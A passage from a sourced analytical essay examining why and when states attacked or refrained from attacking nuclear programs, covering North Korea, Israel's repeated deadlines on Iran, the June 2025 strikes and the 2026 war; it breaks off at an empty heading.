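A second crisis over the same rods began eight years later, in October 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment program. The Agreed Framework collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the year, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and announced in October 2003 that it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods. In January 2004 it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker the cooling pond, which was empty.

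Perry had prepared a strike for this deadline, but it passed without one. The danger to Seoul was the same as before, but destroying Yongbyon would now have left intact an enrichment plant that nobody could locate. The administration of George W. Bush was also about to invade Iraq and did not want a second war. Its secretary of state, Colin Powell, declined to call the situation a crisis. He pointed out that North Korea might already have had two bombs for years and asked what good a few more would do it. That argument holds only if eight bombs are little worse than two, which is doubtful because a country with only two can hardly spare one to test or sell. Negotiations among six countries began in August 2003 but did not stop the reprocessing, so diplomacy explains the decision not to attack less well than it does for 1994.

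In June 2006 North Korea was preparing to launch a long-range missile. Perry and Ashton Carter, by then out of office, publicly urged Bush to destroy it on the launch pad if North Korea refused to stand down. Bush did not, and the missile failed less than a minute into its flight. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October, with a yield of less than a kiloton. Bush responded with UN sanctions and, having failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb, tried to stop it from sharing one. He warned that he would regard any transfer of nuclear weapons or material to other states or terrorists as a grave threat. Attacking after the test would have made little sense as counterproliferation, because the remaining plutonium could have been anywhere.

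By 2017 the red line had moved again, to a missile that could carry a warhead to the American mainland. In January President-elect Donald Trump wrote of this prospect, "It won't happen!" North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile on 4 July, another later that month, and a larger one on 29 November. Between the second and third tests, it exploded what it said was a hydrogen bomb. Trump threatened "fire and fury", his national security adviser spoke openly of preventive war, and newspapers reported that officials were considering a limited "bloody nose" strike.

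The old reasons for restraint had become stronger. North Korea could now retaliate with nuclear weapons as well as artillery. A Pentagon official told members of Congress that only a ground invasion could locate and destroy all its nuclear sites with complete certainty. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, insisted that nobody could take military action on the peninsula without his country's consent. Arguably, the deadline had also not arrived, because North Korea had not shown that a warhead could survive re-entry into the atmosphere. In January 2018 the director of the CIA, Mike Pompeo, said that North Korea was still "a handful of months" from being able to threaten the United States. Trump agreed in March to meet Kim Jong Un, eight months after the first intercontinental missile flew.

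## Iran before 2025: declared deadlines that passed

From 2004 onward, Israeli leaders repeatedly warned that the chance to stop Iran's nuclear program was about to end. Each deadline passed, and nobody bombed Iran's main nuclear sites until June 2025. The warnings were at first about Iran learning to enrich uranium, and later about the size of its stockpile, how deep its plants were buried and its work on a weapon, roughly in that order.

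### Natanz and the "point of no return"

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman writes in *Will Israel Attack Iran* that the inspectors who visited were surprised by how far Iran had come. In June 2003 the IAEA told Iran that it had found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from the site (IAEA 2003). Early in 2004 Prime Minister Ariel Sharon made Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, responsible for ending Iran's nuclear program.

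That October, officials and analysts said in the Los Angeles Times article *Israel May Have Iran in Its Sights* that Israel would not be deterred from attacking if Iran approached a "point of no return". Israeli officials defined that point differently. According to a secret cable from the U.S. Embassy in Tel Aviv (2005), Defense Minister Shaul Mofaz meant operating the enrichment cycle, while Dagan meant completing it without foreign help. Mofaz thought Iran was less than a year from that point, although Dawn's *Iran at the point of no return* (2005) reported that he had told French lawmakers in January that Iran had already reached it. Military intelligence's head of research expected Iran to reach it in early 2007. One Israeli diplomat recalled that in 1993 the government had predicted an Iranian bomb by 1998 at the latest.

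The United States thought there was much more time than Israel did. Herzog (2005), in *The Ticking Clock toward a Nuclear Iran*, explained that Israel was counting the months until Iran mastered enrichment, because Iran could then repeat the process in a hidden plant. The United States was counting until Iran had enough material for a bomb, which it estimated would take at least five years. Even Israel estimated that Iran would need about three more years after mastering enrichment.

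In December 2005 the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, told a parliamentary committee that within three months Iran would have all the know-how it needed to build a bomb, according to AFP's *Iran At Nuclear Point Of No-Return By March Says Israel* (2005). He added that this was not yet a threat to Israel, Marciano reported in *Halutz*. Halutz estimated that an actual weapon was two to ten years away, a range that Yuval Steinitz, a member of parliament, complained was "like saying nothing". Steinitz told Israel National News that Halutz had agreed to stop using the phrase "point of no return".

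Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium in a small cascade of centrifuges, about when Halutz had expected. Israel did not attack. Its officials had already told the American embassy that they did not know where all the targets were and that bombing would only delay the program. The known sites were far apart, some were in built-up areas, and Sharon believed Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah had 11,000 rockets within range of Israel. In August 2007 Dagan told a visiting American official that there was still time to "resolve" the crisis. He listed five parts of Israel's strategy: diplomacy, covert action, blocking Iran's purchases of technology, sanctions and regime change.

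Israel also prepared for an air attack. President Bush reportedly refused to approve one in May 2008 (Sobelman 2018, *Restraining an Ally*). In June, more than a hundred Israeli aircraft took part in an exercise, and the fighters flew 862 nautical miles, almost exactly the distance from Israel to Natanz.

### Fordow and the fueling of Bushehr

In September 2009 President Barack Obama revealed that Iran was building a second secret enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. The discovery led his administration to seek tougher sanctions, which the UN Security Council approved in June 2010.

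Two months later John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, announced a much shorter deadline for a different site, the power reactor that Russia had built at Bushehr and was about to fuel. He first said Israel had eight days to bomb it, then three when he learned that fueling would begin sooner, according to The Washington Times (2010). Like Begin in 1981, he argued that an attack after fueling would spread radiation. But that danger begins only at criticality, which Bushehr did not reach until May 2011, so by Bolton's own reasoning Israel had more than eight months.

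Israel had little reason to use them. *Bolton* quotes Ilan Berman, an Iran specialist, as saying that the reactor was "only tangentially related" to any weapons program and that the enrichment plants were the likelier targets. Russia had promised to take back the spent fuel, which contains the plutonium. Inspectors would watch the plant, and the Obama administration had publicly accepted it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *T Minus Bushehr* (2010). One weakness was that the spent fuel would have to cool in Iran for several years before being shipped, but Iran had no known plant for extracting the plutonium.

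Bolton himself doubted that Israel would attack. Outside the Beltway's *War-Mongering Over Iran And Israel* counted this as his fourth deadline in three years.

### Barak's zone of immunity

In November 2011 Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, said that Iran's program would enter a "zone of immunity" in less than a year, probably in nine months, after which it would be too well protected for an Israeli attack to stop it. At a conference in Herzliya the following February, he said that "whoever says later might find that it will be too late", according to Katz's *Barak*. Iran had just started up Fordow, nearly 100 meters underground.

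Barak's deadline depended on Israel's weapons as well as on Iran's progress. The United States had larger bombs and the aircraft to carry them, so it could wait longer. Leon Panetta, the American defense secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". Barak accepted this but did not want to depend on the United States. By his own account, he told Obama that Israel could not be sure its friend would "show up".

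Sobelman interviewed officials on both sides and could not establish whether Israel meant to attack. In 2011 the government ordered the army and the Mossad to be ready within 15 days, and American intelligence reportedly detected Israeli aircraft probing Iran's air defenses. Yet Tamir Pardo, who had succeeded Dagan at the Mossad, said years later that he had always wondered whether the order was a bluff. Barak said the preparations were "all real, which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it".

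Barak's nine months ran out in August 2012. He recalled that a confidant of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked him that summer about attacking two weeks before the American election, when Obama would feel compelled to support Israel or at least not criticize it. That timing would have depended on the election rather than on progress at Fordow.

Israel's security chiefs and the Obama administration both opposed Israel attacking alone. The administration sent a senior official to Israel every few weeks, reasoning that Israel would not attack while the vice president was on his way. It also told Barak about a bomb it was improving to penetrate sites like Fordow. According to several accounts, Barak then privately told Obama's confidant Rahm Emanuel that he no longer favored a strike.

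Iran continued to install centrifuges at Fordow, its enrichment plant inside a mountain. By May 2013 it had installed 2,710 of the 2,976 centrifuges the plant was designed to hold, though only 696 were enriching uranium, according to *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2013).

### Netanyahu's line at the UN

On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and again tied the deadline to enrichment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Full Text of Netanyahu's U.N. Address* (2012), he divided enrichment into low, medium and high stages and said that the world should stop Iran before it finished the medium stage. He predicted that at current rates Iran would finish that stage "by next spring, at most by next summer", and would then be only months or weeks from having enough material for a bomb.

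He chose enrichment because outsiders could observe it. He said that Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom and that intelligence agencies might never find it. He called the enrichment plants "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target".

Netanyahu did not give a quantity or say who would attack if Iran crossed the line. Analysts took the line to mean 240 to 250 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, enough for one bomb after further enrichment. His timetable reassured Washington because it ruled out an attack before the November election.

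Iran stayed below that figure, although it had produced far more than 250 kilograms in total.

| IAEA report | Total 20 percent gas produced | Still held as gas |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg |
| August 2013 | 372.5 kg | 185.8 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg |

Iran was turning much of the gas into solid uranium oxide, which it said was fuel for a Tehran research reactor that makes medical isotopes. Centrifuges can only enrich gas, so the oxide did not count toward the line. Between the May and August reports, Iran produced 48.5 kilograms of gas, but its stock grew by only 3.8 kilograms.

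Iran could reverse the conversion, but experts disagreed about how quickly. In April 2013 Amos Yadlin, the former head of Israeli military intelligence, said it would take less than a week, which implied that Iran had in effect already crossed the line. He soon changed this to one or two weeks. Mark Hibbs, in Arms Control Wonk's *Reconverting Iran’s U3O8 to UF6* (2013), thought Iran could convert its whole stock of oxide back in a few weeks. But the oxide was under IAEA safeguards, and he expected an immediate crisis if Iran announced it was breaking the seals. Davenport and colleagues added that Iran might lose as much as 60 percent of the material when converting it back. Converting the uranium to oxide therefore gave other governments more warning of a breakout, but it left Iran with most of the material.

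The line also left out Iran's much larger stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, more than six tonnes by May 2013, and its growing number of centrifuges. That autumn the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in four to six weeks, according to Pfeffer. Netanyahu had drawn the line to keep Iran from getting that close, but Iran did so while staying under 240 kilograms.

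By the summer of 2013, when he had expected Iran to reach the line, American and Iranian diplomats were holding secret talks in Oman. Under an interim agreement that took effect in January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent. By July it had diluted 108.4 kilograms of its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent and sent the remaining 100 kilograms for conversion to oxide, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock* warned that Iran still had enough oxide for a weapon if it converted the oxide back to gas and enriched it further.

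### Enrichment to 60 percent

The 2015 nuclear agreement kept Iran further from a bomb until President Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, well beyond Netanyahu's medium stage. That September Israel's new prime minister, Naftali Bennett, told the UN that Iran had crossed every red line.

Bennett still did not bomb Natanz or Fordow. He preferred sabotage and assassinations, which he called "a thousand pinpricks". Israel was also poorly prepared for a larger attack. Eran Lerman, a former deputy national security adviser, writes in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran’s Nuclear Project?* (2025) that Israel spent its money on other missions after the 2015 agreement, and for some time after Trump left it. Hezbollah's rockets and Iran's missiles also still deterred Israel.

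According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, by October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, and could have used its uranium enriched to 60 percent directly in a crude device. Iran had already passed most of the enrichment thresholds, so the remaining question was whether it was turning the uranium into a weapon. Until mid-2024 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Israel cited new intelligence about such work when it attacked in 2025, although Netanyahu had argued in 2012 that nobody should rely on detecting it in time.

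### False alarms or useful threats

The warnings were poor forecasts of a bomb. Iran did not have one in 1998, or in any of the years when officials called its program nearly unstoppable. But most of the later speakers were predicting that an attack would stop working, and the absence of a bomb does not prove them wrong. The stronger evidence against them is that the same officials kept trying to stop Iran after their deadlines had passed. In August 2010 an Iranian spokesman said that the threats had become repetitive and "lost their meaning".

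But some of these warnings were meant to make other governments act. In Tokyo in February 2012, Barak called for faster sanctions "before the Iranians fully enter this immunity zone", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Israel warns Iran may enter nuclear ‘immunity zone’* (2012). The best evidence that this worked comes from American officials. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, told Sobelman that Obama would have imposed the toughest sanctions anyway, but that without the Israeli threat it might have taken "another year or so". American diplomats also used the threat to persuade China, Russia, India and Europe to cooperate. Iran's crude oil exports eventually fell by 60 percent.

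Fear of an Israeli attack also reportedly helped persuade Washington to join in Stuxnet, the computer attack on the centrifuges at Natanz. Burns said this fear also made the administration more eager for talks with Iran. Dagan agreed, and blamed Netanyahu for it. The talks led to the 2015 agreement, so if Netanyahu's threats did postpone an Iranian bomb, they did so partly through a deal he called a "historic mistake".

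It is harder to say how far the threats restrained Iran itself. Hibbs told Ynet in November 2013 that Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack, "especially now". But Iran had started converting gas to oxide before Netanyahu's speech. Its total production had passed 200 kilograms by mid-2012 and was growing by about 15 kilograms a month, so without conversion its stockpile would have reached 240 kilograms around the end of that year. Netanyahu's forecast of spring or summer makes sense only if he had already subtracted the gas Iran was converting. His line may have given Iran a reason to keep converting gas so that its stockpile stayed below the limit.

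## The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran in the early hours of 13 June 2025. Its first targets were the enrichment plant at Natanz, missile launch sites, military commanders and more than a dozen nuclear scientists, according to *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025). On 22 June (the evening of 21 June in Washington), the United States attacked Natanz, the plant inside a mountain at Fordow and the uranium complex at Isfahan.

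Israel attacked Iran on the morning of 13 June, but it had originally meant to attack in late April, before three events around 12 June that look like causes. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors, Iran told the agency that it would open a new enrichment plant, and President Trump's 60-day limit for reaching a nuclear agreement ran out.

### A bomb's worth every month

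Israel's most concrete complaint was about Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran had been making it faster since 5 December 2024, when Fordow's operators began feeding centrifuges uranium already enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, put Fordow's output after this change at more than 34 kilograms a month. In its September edition, the IAEA estimated how much 60 percent uranium Iran had on the day Israel attacked.

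| Date in 2025 | Uranium gas enriched to 60 percent | Bombs' worth, at 41.7 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 274.8 kg | 6.6 |
| 17 May | 408.6 kg | 9.8 |
| 13 June | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

The last column uses the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which at 60 percent enrichment is contained in 25 ÷ 0.60 = 41.7 kilograms of uranium. Dividing 440.9 by 41.7 gives 10.6, which is why Iran is often said to have had enough for about ten bombs. This assumes that Iran would enrich the material further, to about 90 percent, and ignores the uranium-235 lost in the process. The estimate is also rough because the IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan inspections, and it is not the minimum needed for a bomb (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Iran could also have used the 60 percent uranium directly in a crude device, although this was unlikely according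 to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*.

In the 98 days from February to mid-May, the stockpile grew by 133.8 kilograms, or about one bomb's worth a month. This growth does not explain the date of the attack. The most important threshold was arguably the first bomb's worth. In *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters*, the Institute for Science and International Security expected Iran to reach it in the spring of 2022, three years before the attack. At the rates the IAEA measured, Iran passed its tenth bomb's worth in the last week of May 2025 and would have reached the eleventh around the end of June.

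The growth of the stockpile did make delay riskier. A country with material for ten bombs can test one and still have an arsenal, and it can hide a tenth of its stock and still have enough for a weapon. This was a reason to attack sooner rather than later, but it was nearly as strong in May as in June.

### When breakout time is already a few days

Iran's breakout time couldn't be used to set a date either, because it could hardly get any shorter. In May the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon in "probably less than one week", according to Just Security's *Why War?*. On 10 June General Michael Kurilla, the American commander in the Middle East, told senators that Iran could have enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks. The Arms Control Association said Iran had been at this threshold for more than a year.

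These estimates leave out weaponization, which the Arms Control Association thought would take months for a crude device and a year or more for a warhead that a ballistic missile could carry.

The estimates also leave out the chance that inspectors would notice. Inspectors visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, two days before the attack, and the IAEA had reported no diversion of uranium from either site. Iran could have tried to avoid them by moving its 60 percent enriched uranium to a hidden plant. The IAEA could not rule out that such a plant existed, because Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had.

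Any longer warning would have had to come from detecting the work on the weapon itself.

### The weapons scientists

In the summer of 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies learned that Iranian scientists were returning to research that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had halted in 2003. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* (Washington Post, June 2025) that William Burns, then the CIA director, and his colleagues concluded that the scientists were exploring ways to build a crude bomb more quickly if Khamenei chose to. The Biden administration asked Iran about the research, but the scientists carried on.

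Israel showed its allies a dossier that gave a more alarming account. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* describes its contents based on a source, as the magazine did not see the material itself. According to the dossier, a secret "Special Progress Group" had formed about six years earlier to shorten the time between an order from Khamenei and a finished bomb. It was led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of Iran's weapons program, whom Israel assassinated in 2020. Israel said the group had sped up its work at the end of 2024, when Iran had lost many of its air defenses and its allies were collapsing.

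David Albright, an American physicist whom intelligence agencies consult, told The Economist that Western agencies generally accepted most of this, but two claims were new to him. The first was that the scientists had hidden some nuclear material from the IAEA, though the dossier did not make clear how far Iran had enriched it. The second was that the scientists were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force for the first time. Israel took this to mean that work on fitting a warhead to a missile would soon begin. Even if Israel was right, the work could have taken a long time.

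American analysts did not think any of this amounted to a decision to build a bomb. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, quoted by The Cipher Brief, they wrote that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the old program. According to Shih and colleagues, the Americans found nothing startlingly new in Israel's later briefings and kept to their view until the attack.

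Israeli officials privately agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon, a person they had briefed told the Post. Ynet's *Operation Narnia* reports that neither the CIA nor the Mossad thought Iran had begun weaponization. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, said there had never been a "smoking gun", although some research was hard to explain as civilian.

In public Israel went much further. On 13 June its army said that Iran was secretly developing every part of a weapon and was close to the "point of no return", a phrase Israeli officials had used about enrichment twenty years earlier. A column in The Jerusalem Post stated that Khamenei had ordered a breakout, but later questioned whether he had. Netanyahu said on the day of the attack that Iran could have a weapon within a year, or within months. The person briefed by the Israelis accused Netanyahu of "taking the inch and running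 a mile with it", but did not think the Israelis had distorted their intelligence.

### Whether the missing order mattered

John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, thought the dispute over Khamenei's order missed the point. At a closed Senate hearing on 17 June, he compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards to its opponent's one-yard line, and argued that it would be silly to say such a team did not intend to score. Trump agreed. He answered "I don't care what she said" when a reporter reminded him of the March assessment presented by Tulsi Gabbard, his director of national intelligence.

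One weakness of the comparison is that Iran had been on the one-yard line for more than a year. A team that wanted to score would have done so by then, but a government that was hedging might well stop there. Iran's behavior fits the American assessment at least as well as it fits Ratcliffe's. The Arms Control Association reached a similar view, finding that neither American nor Israeli intelligence agencies had reported a significant shift in Iran's thinking in the days before the attack. Grossi also said on 17 June that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

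Israel's better argument was that it might miss an Iranian move to build a bomb, whatever Khamenei intended at the time. An Israeli official asked the Post what would happen if Iran broke out and "there is no way for us to notice". By the spring of 2025, according to Ynet, Israeli analysts were no longer confident that they would find out in time if Khamenei changed his mind. A government that believes this has reason to act before he gives an order. The Arms Control Association answers that inspectors would have caught a breakout at the declared plants. That is probably true, but it doesn't cover the later work of turning the uranium into a weapon.

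The association also saw Israel's choice of targets as a sign that Israel did not fear an imminent bomb. Fordow had made about 90 percent of Iran's new uranium enriched to 60 percent that spring, yet Israel did not try to disrupt it in the opening strikes. This is weak evidence, because Israel had no weapon that could destroy Fordow. Killing the scientists was the most direct action Israel could take against weaponization. An Israeli commander told Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that planners had examined about 100 scientists and chosen the most valuable, in an operation that took years to prepare.

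Fear of missing a secret decision might explain why Israel attacked, but not why it attacked in June, because any month could have been the last safe one if Israel could not predict the point of no return.

### When Israel made its decision

Accounts of when Israel planned the strikes are fairly consistent. An official told Israel Hayom (2025) that work on the final plan began in October 2024. That month Israeli aircraft destroyed much of Iran's air defenses in response to an Iranian missile attack. Israel had also crippled Hezbollah, whose rockets had helped deter earlier attacks. Netanyahu said he gave the order in November to eliminate the nuclear program, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu*. The Jerusalem Post reports that planners had feared a quick victory was beyond them, but that military intelligence changed its approach in February or March 2025 and the plans were ready by April.

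Senior Israeli officials said privately that they had decided by March to attack by June at the latest, with or without the United States. One person told the Post that they chose this deadline because Iran would have rebuilt its air defenses by the second half of the year. In Ynet's *Netanyahu reveals*, the prime minister says he first set the date for late April.

Netanyahu gave his account after the attack had begun, when he had an interest in appearing far-sighted. The best check on his account is American intelligence, which noticed Israel's preparations late in 2024 and warned that an attack was likely in the first half of 2025. That warning came months before the events that supposedly provoked the attack.

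| Possible cause | When it happened | Could it explain a plan to attack in late April? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of Iran's air defenses and of Hezbollah | Autumn 2024 | Yes |
| Intelligence on weapons research | From summer 2024 | Yes |
| Faster growth of the 60 percent stockpile | From December 2024 | Partly, since Netanyahu had already given his order |
| IAEA Board's finding | 12 June 2025 | No |
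| Iran's notice of a new plant | 12 June 2025 | No |
| End of Trump's 60 days | About 12 June 2025 | No |

The officials who spoke to Shih and colleagues said that Israel had seized an opportunity to damage a weakened enemy, and that new intelligence about Iran rushing to build a bomb was not the main reason for the attack. The intelligence probably mattered more for winning support within Israel. The country's security chiefs had opposed an attack in 2012, but in 2025, according to The Economist, the intelligence dossier helped persuade them to support one.

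### The events of 12 June

The IAEA Board's finding mostly concerned old activity. The Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to adopt the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It was the first such finding in 20 years. The dispute was about undeclared nuclear material at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency had concluded that the sites belonged to a secret program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018.

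The resolution did concern the present, since it said that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. But it did not say that Iran was building a weapon. It also supported the talks between the United States and Iran, and it put off deciding when to formally report the breach. Anyone who cited the resolution as grounds for an attack the next day had to ignore those last two provisions.

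Iran responded to the resolution the same day, writing to the IAEA that it intended to set up an enrichment plant at Isfahan and replace older centrifuges at Fordow with faster ones. The agency replied that it would inspect the Isfahan plant on 13 June, then canceled the visit because of the bombing. Iran's government said it had "no choice but to respond" to the resolution, according to DW, so the vote led to the announcement. Neither can have led to the attack, since Netanyahu said in a television interview that he had set the exact date about two weeks earlier.

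The resolution and the announcement still made the attack easier to defend, because Israel could point to an official finding against Iran and an Iranian promise to enrich more. Israel could have anticipated the vote when it chose the date, though Netanyahu attributed the date to a military recommendation.

The 60-day limit was loose. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 March that Trump had sent Khamenei a letter demanding a new agreement within two months. Two months from the letter would have ended by 19 May at the latest, but NewsX (2025), citing CNN, says that the count began with the first round of talks on 12 April. After Israel attacked, Trump wrote in his *Truth Social Posts of June 13, 2025* that "today is day 61", although it was at least day 62 counting from 12 April. He had not planned to use force on a particular day. American and Iranian negotiators had a sixth round of talks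 planned for 15 June, and Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Trump opposed an Israeli attack until it began.

### From late April to 13 June

Netanyahu said that the April attack was postponed for operational reasons. Shih and colleagues attribute the delay to Trump, who summoned Netanyahu to Washington on 7 April and told him that the United States would negotiate directly with Iran. Trump also refused his request for the large American bombs that might reach Fordow. Both explanations may be true, but in June Netanyahu was hoping that Trump would join the war, which gave him a reason not to mention that Trump had held him back.

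By June, Israel had several reasons not to wait much longer, apart from Iran's air defenses. The Mossad had smuggled drones and missile launchers into Iran, and Israeli officials said the risk of discovery influenced the timing. General Kurilla, who had helped Israel make its war plans, was about to retire. Israeli officials also worried that Trump's envoy would accept an agreement that let Iran get a bomb eventually. Attacking after such an agreement would have meant openly defying Trump. The prospect of an agreement may have mattered a good deal, since another round of talks was two days away when Israel attacked, though there were also reports that the talks were near a stalemate.

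Israel was also worried about Iran's missiles. According to Just Security, Israel estimated that Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles and planned to have 8,000 within two years, having quickly repaired factories that Israel bombed in October 2024. More missiles would have made Iran's retaliation for any later attack more destructive. But like the uranium, the missiles were accumulating gradually, so they did not create a specific deadline for an attack.

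Some Israelis thought the government should have waited. Danny Citrinowicz, who once ran the Iran desk in military intelligence's research department, said it should have given "the political route a chance". His was a minority view. The strongest reply to him is that Israel expected Iran to be better defended by the end of the year, so an attack would have been harder if diplomacy failed.

### Trump's decision

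The United States had also prepared early. After Netanyahu presented Israel's intelligence at the White House on 4 February, American and Israeli officers drew up three options, ranging from refueling Israeli aircraft to an American-led bombing mission, but Trump preferred to negotiate.

Trump changed his mind in the first days of Israel's campaign. Israel quickly won control of the air over Iran, and Al-Monitor reports that Trump openly admired this success, spoke to Netanyahu daily and saw a unique opportunity to hit the nuclear program. According to RNZ (2025), he mainly wanted to be sure that an attack would be decisive against sites such as Fordow and would not drag the United States into a long war. Israel's success greatly eased his concern about a long war. American officials were also confident in the bombs they would use against the sites, although nobody had used them in this way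 before.

Accounts of when Trump decided to strike differ by a few days. To Vima reports that he approved the attack plans on Tuesday 17 June but withheld the final order to see whether Iran would give up enrichment. According to Freiberg's *When Trump joined the war*, Israel's Channel 12 dated the decision to the 18th. On the 19th the White House announced that he would decide "within the next two weeks". Star Tribune's *Shifting views and misdirection* reports that this was almost entirely a deception, and that he gave the order less than 30 hours later. Officials told Axios (*It was a headfake*, 2025) that he would still have called off the mission if Iran had offered a diplomatic opening.

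### Trigger, deadline and opportunity

The trigger for Israel's attack was its military success in the autumn of 2024, when it broke Hezbollah and much of Iran's air defense within a few weeks. Reports of Iranian weapons research had arrived that summer and probably contributed. But American officials had the same reports and did not conclude that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and Israel began planning the attack in its final form only after that success.

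Iran's weakness, which Israel had largely created, gave Israel the opportunity to strike. After October, Israel destroyed air defenses in Lebanon, Syria and Iraq so that its aircraft could reach Iran more safely.

Israeli officials privately gave the second half of 2025 as their deadline. They expected Iran to have rebuilt its air defenses by then, which would end the opportunity for a strike. Unlike the deadlines at Osirak and al-Kibar, which were set by a step in the nuclear program, the start-up of a reactor, this one would have been the same if Iran had stopped enriching in March. The point of no return that Israel announced on 13 June had no identifiable date.

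Israel's success after 13 June prompted the United States to attack while the airspace over Iran was open, which it might not have been after the Israeli campaign ended. Trump faced no comparable deadline from Iran's nuclear program. His 60-day deadline had passed without an American attack, his two-week timeline for deciding was a ruse, and the bombs he used on Fordow could have reached it just as well in July.

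## The war on Iran from February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, beginning a war that was still unresolved in December. They had wrecked Iran's enrichment plants eight months earlier, and there was no public evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment. The attack is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments attack nuclear programs only when a milestone is near.

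### What the strikes of June 2025 left

The June 2025 bombing destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and at least badly damaged the underground plants there and at Fordow, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. In a document that November, the White House said only that they had "significantly degraded" the program, as PolitiFact (2026) pointed out.

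The strikes did much less damage to the uranium. Most of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, about ten bombs' worth, was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told Congress that the tunnels were too deep for even the largest American bunker-buster. The United States had therefore bombed only the entrances, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026).

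Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In July 2025 its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's Board asked for a full account of the uranium. The IAEA reported that by late February its inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that had not been bombed, but none of those that had. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for more than eight months.

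Two underground sites caused particular concern. One was the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had never seen and could not precisely locate. The other was Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex less than two miles from Natanz that Iran began digging in 2020. One analyst told Iran International that it lay 300 to 450 feet under granite, perhaps beyond the reach of American bombs. Iran said the complex was for assembling centrifuges, but David Albright thought it was large enough to hold an enrichment plant as well.

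### The nuclear argument

In a video posted soon after the first American strikes, Trump said the war was needed to eliminate "imminent threats", according to The Straits Times' *Questions cloud Trump’s case for war against Iran*. He accused Iran of trying to rebuild its nuclear program. A week earlier, on 21 February, his envoy Steve Witkoff had said Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material.

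Witkoff's estimate would have been reasonable before June 2025. By February 2026 Iran would have had to recover its 60 percent uranium and feed it into working centrifuges. The IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but could not tell the purpose of either. The Arms Control Association found no evidence that Iran was digging out the stockpile or enriching uranium, and concluded that Iran would need longer to build a weapon than before the 2025 strikes.

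The association opposed the war, but one of Trump's officials conceded its main point. He told reporters on 28 February that Iran ultimately wanted nuclear weapons, but that "in the short term" the threat came from its conventional missiles. On 2 March Grossi said the IAEA saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". The next day CNN asked him whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb, and he said "no". Grossi's inspectors had been shut out of the most important sites, so they could have missed work on a weapon. But the American and Israeli governments had their own intelligence, and neither Trump nor Netanyahu presented evidence of such work.

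### The talks

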